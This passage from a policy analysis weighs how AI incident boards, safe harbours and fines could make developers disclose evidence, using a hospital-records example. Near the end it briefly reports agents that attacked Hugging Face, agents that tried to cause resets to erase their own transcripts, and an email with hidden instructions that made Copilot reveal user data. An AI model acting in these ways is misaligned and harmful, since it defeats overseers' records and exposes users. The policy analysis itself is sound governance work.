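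A board with subpoena power can demand every document about a training run and still need the company's engineers to explain which ones matter. An AI bill would therefore also need terms for company participation, such as the NTSB's rules that parties must share what they find, keep their lawyers out of the investigation and leave the analysis to NTSB staff.

Senator Mark Warner's proposal (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within 90 days. The secretary and the heads of NIST and CISA would each choose at least one member. These members would know the subject, but NIST also houses the federal centre that tests AI models. If one of the centre's tests went wrong, as one did at the UK AI Security Institute, members chosen by the officials in charge of the centre would help judge it. Markey's board would be better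 placed to criticise the government, because the agencies under review would not choose its members.

In November a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links the proposal to a series of technology outages and reports that lawmakers are also seeking safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Markey's bill does not address whether a board should also investigate ordinary software failures, such as a faulty update that shuts down hospitals without an attack. A board that covered these failures would investigate more often and gain experience faster, but it would have to divide its specialists between ordinary software and AI.

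The table compares the current reporting rules with Markey's proposal, the most detailed of the federal plans for a board.

| Rules | What triggers them | What the company must do | Who investigates | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic damage or dangerous deception | Send a short report within 15 days | The law requires no investigation | Exemption from public-records requests |
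| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches on the Commission's reading | Report without undue delay; signatories also analyse the cause | The developer | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing; officials protect trade secrets |
| October federal practices | Control incidents and near misses in training and testing | Nothing, because they are voluntary | The developer | The general exemption for confidential business information |
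| Markey's bill | AI agents' attacks on federal systems or critical infrastructure, and near misses | Answer subpoenas | Five board members and their technical staff | The board assigns no fault or liability |

A board also has to hear about incidents before it can investigate them, and either of two congressional proposals could supply it with cases. Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, has proposed a separate bill on incident reporting. PYMNTS reports that he thinks it has a better chance of bipartisan support on its own than as part of a broad AI law. A wider draft from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

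None of these proposals is law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats have signalled they will investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

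The change may help Markey's bill pass but also make the board's job harder. On election night, replying to a suggestion of televised trials for technology executives, Markey wrote that somebody would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" that Democrats would be printing. A company deciding what to tell a no-fault board will also consider what a congressional committee might do with the same documents. A rule that bars a report from court does not stop Congress from using it in a hearing, and a senator has already used OpenAI's own published account against it.

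### Safe harbour or full liability

GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Kara argues that developers' voluntary inquiries have produced useful lessons but left important questions open because their scope was narrow. His brief would also specify what data developers must preserve, and require them to plan repairs and show that they had made them. It recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

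A trial of legal protection makes sense because there is little evidence that such protection makes people more candid. A trial also lets lawmakers withdraw the protection if companies accept it but tell investigators nothing new.

The main difficulty is deciding what a safe harbour protects companies from. LawAI suggests that the EU's AI Office could treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them. It could do this through guidance, without new legislation, but it has no power over private lawsuits. California could waive its own penalties, but that would not stop a Texas hospital from suing under Texas law. A nationwide US safe harbour from damages would need an act of Congress.

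The opposing view is that developers should remain fully liable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would require federal testing before a developer releases a model. The testers could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if they missed their deadline. The institute therefore regards liability for severe harms, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop for the other requirements. On this view, a developer that expects to pay for the damage will test carefully even when the government is too slow or understaffed to check.

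This is a strong argument against excusing companies from paying for the harm they cause, but a weaker one against protecting what they tell investigators. A developer can remain liable for every corrupted patient record even if a court refuses to admit as evidence the account it gave to a safety board.

Supporters of liability could answer that a large enough fine for concealment would get the same account without any protection. The hospital example shows how large it would have to be. The claimants have an even chance of finding the engineer's March memo, and volunteering it costs the developer $6 million more than silence. Suppose a law required the developer to hand the memo over, and fined it if the memo came to light later. The developer would pay the fine only if somebody found the memo, so:

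*Smallest effective fine = cost of candour ÷ chance of discovery*

If the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, the fine must exceed $12 million to make silence cost more than volunteering the memo. California's maximum fine of $1 million would add only $500,000 to the expected cost of silence. If the chance of discovery were 10 per cent, volunteering the memo would cost $10.8 million more than silence without a fine, and the fine would have to exceed $108 million.

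European fines could be that large, since 3 per cent of turnover is $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover. But if the chance of discovery were 1 per cent, the fine would have to be almost $1.2 billion. Large fines work worst when the developer is the only witness, which is also when investigators most need it to talk.

Protecting the material that developers disclose reduces the fine that lawmakers need to deter concealment. If the claimants cannot obtain or use the copy of the memo that the developer gives to investigators, but can still look for the original in the developer's files, their chance of finding it stays at 50 per cent. Volunteering the memo then costs the developer almost nothing, so even a $1 million fine makes concealment more expensive than disclosure. The claimants are no worse off than they would be against a company that kept quiet, though they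 are worse off than they would be against one that would have disclosed the memo without protection.

A bill can both shield companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, as in a proposal IAPS describes. Independent auditors could help catch companies that leave information out of their reports.

AI incident rules should treat facts differently from explanations. The developer would have to report a fixed list of facts, keep the transcripts, and give both to the people its system harmed, who could use them in court. What engineers told investigators about why the failure happened, and any analysis the developer wrote for the investigators after the incident, could not be used in damages suits. A developer that withheld or falsified information would lose this protection and pay a fine.

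The bill would also have to say what prosecutors may do with those explanations. The test that judges apply to American hospitals' safety analyses is a reasonable starting point. It requires, among other things, that the evidence not be reasonably available elsewhere. AI cases may often meet that condition, because so much of the evidence exists only inside the company. If judges routinely released engineers' interviews for that reason, the promise would soon be worth little. Requiring developers to keep good original records would give prosecutors another source of evidence.

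## One AI failure under five sets of rules

The developer in the hospital example holds its agent's transcripts and the engineer's March memo. After the accident, somebody will interview the engineer, and somebody may write a final report. Who sees these four pieces of evidence depends on who investigates and under what rules.

As before, the claims total $40 million. The memo raises the claimants' chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, which adds $12 million to the expected damages. The claimants have an even chance of finding the memo on their own, so a developer that stays silent expects to pay $18 million. The engineer wrote the memo before any investigation began, so none of the five sets of rules makes it secret, and claimants can always demand it from the developer. The rules differ mainly in how likely the claimants are to learn that it exists.

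### Inquiries the company controls

In a lawyer-led inquiry, the developer's law firm and its consultants can see everything. The claimants can demand the memo and the transcripts, and can question the engineer under oath about what she knew, but they ordinarily can't find out what she told the lawyers. The lawyers may never ask for a final report, because a court might order the developer to hand it over, as happened to Capital One.

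The developer gets legal advice based on a full account without adding to its expected damages, but it has no such reason to tell anyone else. If it gives the memo to a regulator without legal protection and the memo reaches the claimants, its expected bill rises to $24 million. Even if the claimants find the memo themselves, other hospitals may learn nothing. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public. The developer could settle in exchange for the claimants' silence while another hospital goes on running the same agent.

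Suppose the developer instead invites outside researchers, on terms like those OpenAI gave METR. They read transcripts that the developer supplies and talk to the engineer, but they see the memo only if the agreed questions cover it. OpenAI's terms excluded its safeguards and its own investigation, so a similar agreement could easily exclude a warning that managers had set aside. The developer makes its cuts to the report before the researchers publish it.

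No special rule keeps that report out of court. Claimants could also seek a court order for the researchers' interview notes, because a confidentiality agreement doesn't bind a judge. Notes taken by the developer's lawyers, however, would usually be privileged. An engineer who knows this may say less to the researchers than to the lawyers.

The developer gains credibility, and perhaps a better explanation of the fault than its own staff would have found. If the researchers quote the memo, sharing it costs the developer the full $6 million. If the memo was outside their scope, the developer pays nothing extra and still gets much of the credit. These terms therefore favour a developer that shares information about its agent but says little about its managers' conduct.

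Researchers working as guests also have to accept some of the company's statements. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not restore them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves. In the hospital case, the claimants would want exact times because these would show how long the agent ran before anybody stopped it.

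### A public report or a private review

If a transport-style board investigated, the developer would join as a party and hand over the memo and the transcripts, which the hospital and the maker of the records software could also see. Under the NTSB's practice, the engineer's interview might go into the public docket, and claimants could use the factual reports in court but not the board's conclusions. If the memo also went into the docket, being candid would again cost the developer $6 million.

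Lawmakers could give the developer more protection by barring the whole report from damages suits and telling the board to keep the memo and the interview out of the docket. The board would still publish its report, including the fact that an engineer had warned of the fault in March. Jurors would never see the report, but the claimants' lawyers would read it and could use the date to request the memo. If this raised their chance of getting it from 0.5 to 0.9, candour would cost the developer (0.9 − 0.5) × $12 million, or $4.8 million, while the extra protection would have saved it only $1.2 million.

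In return, the developer would see the other parties' evidence. In the earlier calculation about 20 other hospitals running the same agent, evidence that prevented half of the expected accidents saved $4.8 million, less than the $6 million cost of joining. Under the more protective rules, the developer would break even. Wei and Heim likewise argue that participants cooperate with the NTSB partly because they want information about the accident and because the Board has no regulatory power.

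Under medical-style privilege, by contrast, nobody publishes an account of the accident. The developer interviews the engineer and analyses the failure inside a protected system, then sends the analysis to a safety organisation. Claimants cannot obtain the interview or the analysis, but they can still seek the memo and the transcripts through discovery. Because they have no new lead, their chance of finding the memo stays at 0.5, and candour adds nothing to the developer's expected costs.

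The developer can learn from similar failures elsewhere if other developers take part. The hospital gets the least from this arrangement because it may never hear the developer's explanation of what happened to its records.

Companies may still not take part even if candour would do them no harm. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery, but the survey recorded only what they expected to do. NASA ran a confidential scheme for reporting close calls on American railways, similar to its admired scheme for pilots, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective.

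### A board that can compel answers

Under the last set of rules, an AI board can demand documents and test results and require the engineer to answer questions. The hospital gets a factual record that it can use in court, but the engineer's interview, the developer's analysis and the board's copy of the memo cannot be used in damages suits.

If the board's published report gives the claimants no new lead, disclosure costs the developer nothing. But the board can avoid giving them a lead only by leaving out the March warning, which may be the most important fact in the case. Other hospitals would want to know that the developer had been told of the fault and had left the agent running. If the board mentions the warning, the claimants' chance of getting the memo rises back to 0.9, and disclosure costs the developer $4.8 million.

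The board therefore can't tell the public about the warning and promise the developer that disclosure will cost it nothing. It should publish the warning, and lawmakers should raise the cost of staying silent. As calculated earlier, a $12 million fine, owed only if a hidden memo later surfaces, offsets the full $6 million cost of unprotected disclosure. With the board's protections, a $9.6 million fine is enough.

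| Rules | What claimants can use besides the memo and transcripts | Their chance of getting the memo if the developer volunteers it | Cost of candour | Fine that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer-led inquiry, memo then given to outsiders | The engineer's sworn testimony | 1.0 | $6 million | $12 million |
| Voluntary access, memo published | Possibly the researchers' report and notes | 1.0 | $6 million | $12 million |
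| Transport-style board, memo in the docket | Factual reports and perhaps the interview | 1.0 | $6 million | $12 million |
| Transport-style board, whole report inadmissible | Nothing from the report, though they can read it | 0.9 | $4.8 million | $9.6 million |
| Medical-style privilege | Nothing from the review | 0.5 | Nothing | None needed |
| Compulsory AI board, warning published | The hospital's factual record | 0.9 | $4.8 million | $9.6 million |
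| Compulsory AI board, warning left out | The hospital's factual record | 0.5 | Nothing | None needed |

Claimants can question the engineer under oath about the facts in every row, whatever happens to her interview.

### Changing one number

These figures are sensitive to the assumption that the claimants have only a 0.3 chance of winning without the memo. Good transcripts and repeated tests might prove that the agent was defective, regardless of what the developer knew. Suppose this evidence raises their chance without the memo to 0.5 and nothing else changes.

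The memo now adds only 0.1 × $40 million, or $4 million, to the expected damages. Unprotected disclosure costs $2 million instead of $6 million. The published but inadmissible report costs $1.6 million, and the fine that offsets unprotected disclosure falls from $12 million to $4 million. Every cost in the table fell by two-thirds because one number changed, and no lawyer could estimate that number with confidence before a trial. The order of the regimes stayed the same, so it is more reliable than the amounts. A legislature that wrote a $12 million fine into a statute would be relying on a guess, and would do better to let a court set the fine according to how much the hidden evidence mattered.

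Better records make candour cheaper in this version, but they do not help the developer overall. They strengthen the claimants' case from the start, which raises the developer's expected bill if it stays silent from $18 million to $22 million. A developer may therefore support legal protection for its analysis but oppose a duty to keep transcripts, which is another reason for lawmakers to link the two.

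The calculation also covers only private damages. In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In November, it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents (Emergent, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). This could matter a great deal to a developer that fears a regulator, but the hospital could still sue, so disclosing the memo would still cost $6 million.

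### Where protection should stop

A rule that protects new analysis but not existing records seems easy to apply in the hospital case. It protects the engineer's explanation after the accident but not the March memo, which already existed. The rule is harder to apply to near misses.

Suppose the agent had almost overwritten some files in March, and the engineer had written her memo to analyse that near miss for the board. The memo would have been protected analysis when she wrote it, but after the accident it would be the best evidence of what the developer knew. This might happen often. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. They also report general agreement that nobody should punish people for reporting their own near misses, since no harm has occurred.

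That reason is weaker once the same fault has injured somebody. Lawmakers could protect the analysis of a near miss only if the developer acts on it. If the developer did nothing and the fault later caused harm, the claimants could use the memo. If it made a reasonable repair that failed, the memo would stay protected, but the claimants could still prove when the developer learned of the fault and what it did next. People would argue about whether two failures had the same cause, but the condition would give the developer a reason to repair the agent as well as report the fault.

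Protection should also end if the developer conceals or destroys evidence, but losing it may be a weak deterrent. Suppose reading the engineer's interview to the jury would raise the claimants' chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7, adding $4 million to the expected damages. A developer that hides the memo has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and losing protection for the interview, so the expected penalty is $2 million. If the board publishes the warning, hiding the memo saves $4.8 million. To remove the incentive to hide it, lawmakers would also need to fine a developer that is caught at least $5.6 million.

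The threat of losing protection is even weaker if the engineer said very little, because the protection then covers very little. The penalty also must not fall on her. If she told the board about the memo and a manager later deleted it, the company should lose its protection, but she should keep hers.

Destroyed evidence is a harder problem, because a fine that depends on the memo surfacing has no effect if nobody can find it. The board would need to look for gaps, for example by comparing the developer's files with its backups and access logs, but it could not treat every gap as misconduct. Wijk and colleagues found that most of their transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. Some agents tried to cause a reset that would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts, though there was no sign that they succeeded.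 A developer should have to store its logs where the agent cannot reach them, and should lose protection if it fails to take reasonable care of them.

The paper that IAPS summarises suggests another way to enforce good faith, in which developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part honestly. The government would not have to collect a fine from a company that had run out of money. In the hospital case, however, the deposit would have to be $9.6 million to offset what the company would lose by being candid, and a start-up might not be able to raise that much.

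### Compelling testimony and limiting its use

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems by seven features: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter is anonymous, and what happens after a report. A lawmaker can choose each of these separately. In the hospital case, facts and explanations seem to need different choices, which fits Wei and Heim's suggestion that learning and accountability may require separate systems.

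The rules could require the developer to send a regulator a short notice soon after discovering the accident and to add details as it learned them. Wei and Heim think such a phased duty may suit serious AI incidents. The engineer would explain the failure to a separate board with no power to punish. People tend to trust such boards more, and a regulator may be reluctant to invite reports that reflect badly on its own work.

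The notice would need an exact list of facts, because companies exploit vague or generous definitions. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies failed to report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study in which states that closed this loophole received 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

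In the United States, the engineer has a constitutional right to refuse to answer questions if her answers might incriminate her. Officials can compel her to answer only if they promise not to use her testimony, or any evidence they find through it, to prosecute her. If prosecutors charge her later, they have to prove that their evidence did not come from her testimony.

This can be difficult. In 1990 an appeal court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide who had testified to Congress on television under such a promise, because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The same thing could happen after an AI accident if engineers described the failure at a public hearing before prosecutors had spoken to anybody.

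A board could reduce the problem by giving a court sealed copies of the memo, the transcripts and the release approvals before interviewing anyone. Prosecutors could later show that they got these records without using the interviews. The promise would protect the engineer but not the developer, since companies have no right against self-incrimination. To restrict the use of her testimony against her employer, lawmakers would need a separate provision.

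### What to tell victims and rivals

Hoefer argues that people will deal with AI harms more easily if they all work from the same factual record. Besides the transcript and the other original records, the hospital should get a list of the files the agent changed and the date of any earlier warning about the fault. The developer will object most to sharing that date, because it raises the claimants' chance of finding the memo. But without it, the hospital could not tell an unforeseeable failure from one the developer had been warned about.

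Every organisation the agent affected should get the part of the record that concerns it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to a later OpenAI update reported by The Decoder. A settlement with one victim should not let the developer withhold the facts from the others.

Rival developers would need the test that revealed the fault and a description of the repair, so that they could test their own agents for it. They would not need the training data or the customer's name. If the test is a piece of software, a rival could run it the same day. The board could pass it on, so competitors would not have to meet to discuss their products. Wei and Heim list the effect of antitrust law on sharing safety information among the questions that policymakers should settle in advance.

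Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It is meant to manage risks to national security and public safety, so the companies might not think it covers an agent that overwrites hospital files. How they use the agreement in practice is also unclear.

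Some tests are dangerous to publish. Ezell and colleagues describe testers who used an email with hidden instructions to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent reveal a user's sensitive information. Anyone with a copy of that email might have tried it on other people's accounts. A board should send such a test privately to the developers whose agents may be vulnerable, and publish it only after they have had time to respond. This delay isn't needed for a fault that nobody can exploit, such as the one that overwrote the hospital's files.

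### Where the analogies fail

A pilots' reporting scheme can lose some of its reporters and still receive thousands of reports. If there were five leading AI developers and one refused to take part, the scheme would lose a fifth of the companies, perhaps the one with the most accidents. This is a reason to compel evidence instead of relying on volunteers. Aviation's joint programmes also depend on unions, which Wei and Heim describe as virtually non-existent in the AI industry. If an AI company copied the FAA's three-member committees, the engineer might have no representative independent of the employer.

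Aviation's promises to forgive honest mistakes do not suit a manager who knowingly left a faulty agent running. Under the compulsory board's rules, he could tell the board his reasons, and the claimants could not use the interview against the company. They could still use the release approval and any reply he wrote to the memo, because those records existed before the accident. The jury could therefore still learn what he decided and when.

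A board can also rerun an AI agent, which no investigator can do with a crashed aircraft. The developer should repair the agent immediately to protect other hospitals, but if the board then tests the repaired version, it might wrongly conclude that the fault never existed. The developer should therefore have to save an exact copy of the original model, its instructions and its tools before changing anything.

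Governments may have their own reasons for secrecy. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models in August 2026, but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The official designing the federal process for reporting incidents comes from the defence department. If officials classified a report because it described a method of attack, a hospital might be unable to find out what had happened to its patients' records. A statute could let officials withhold the method, but it should still entitle the hospital to a list of the files the agent changed and when it changed them.
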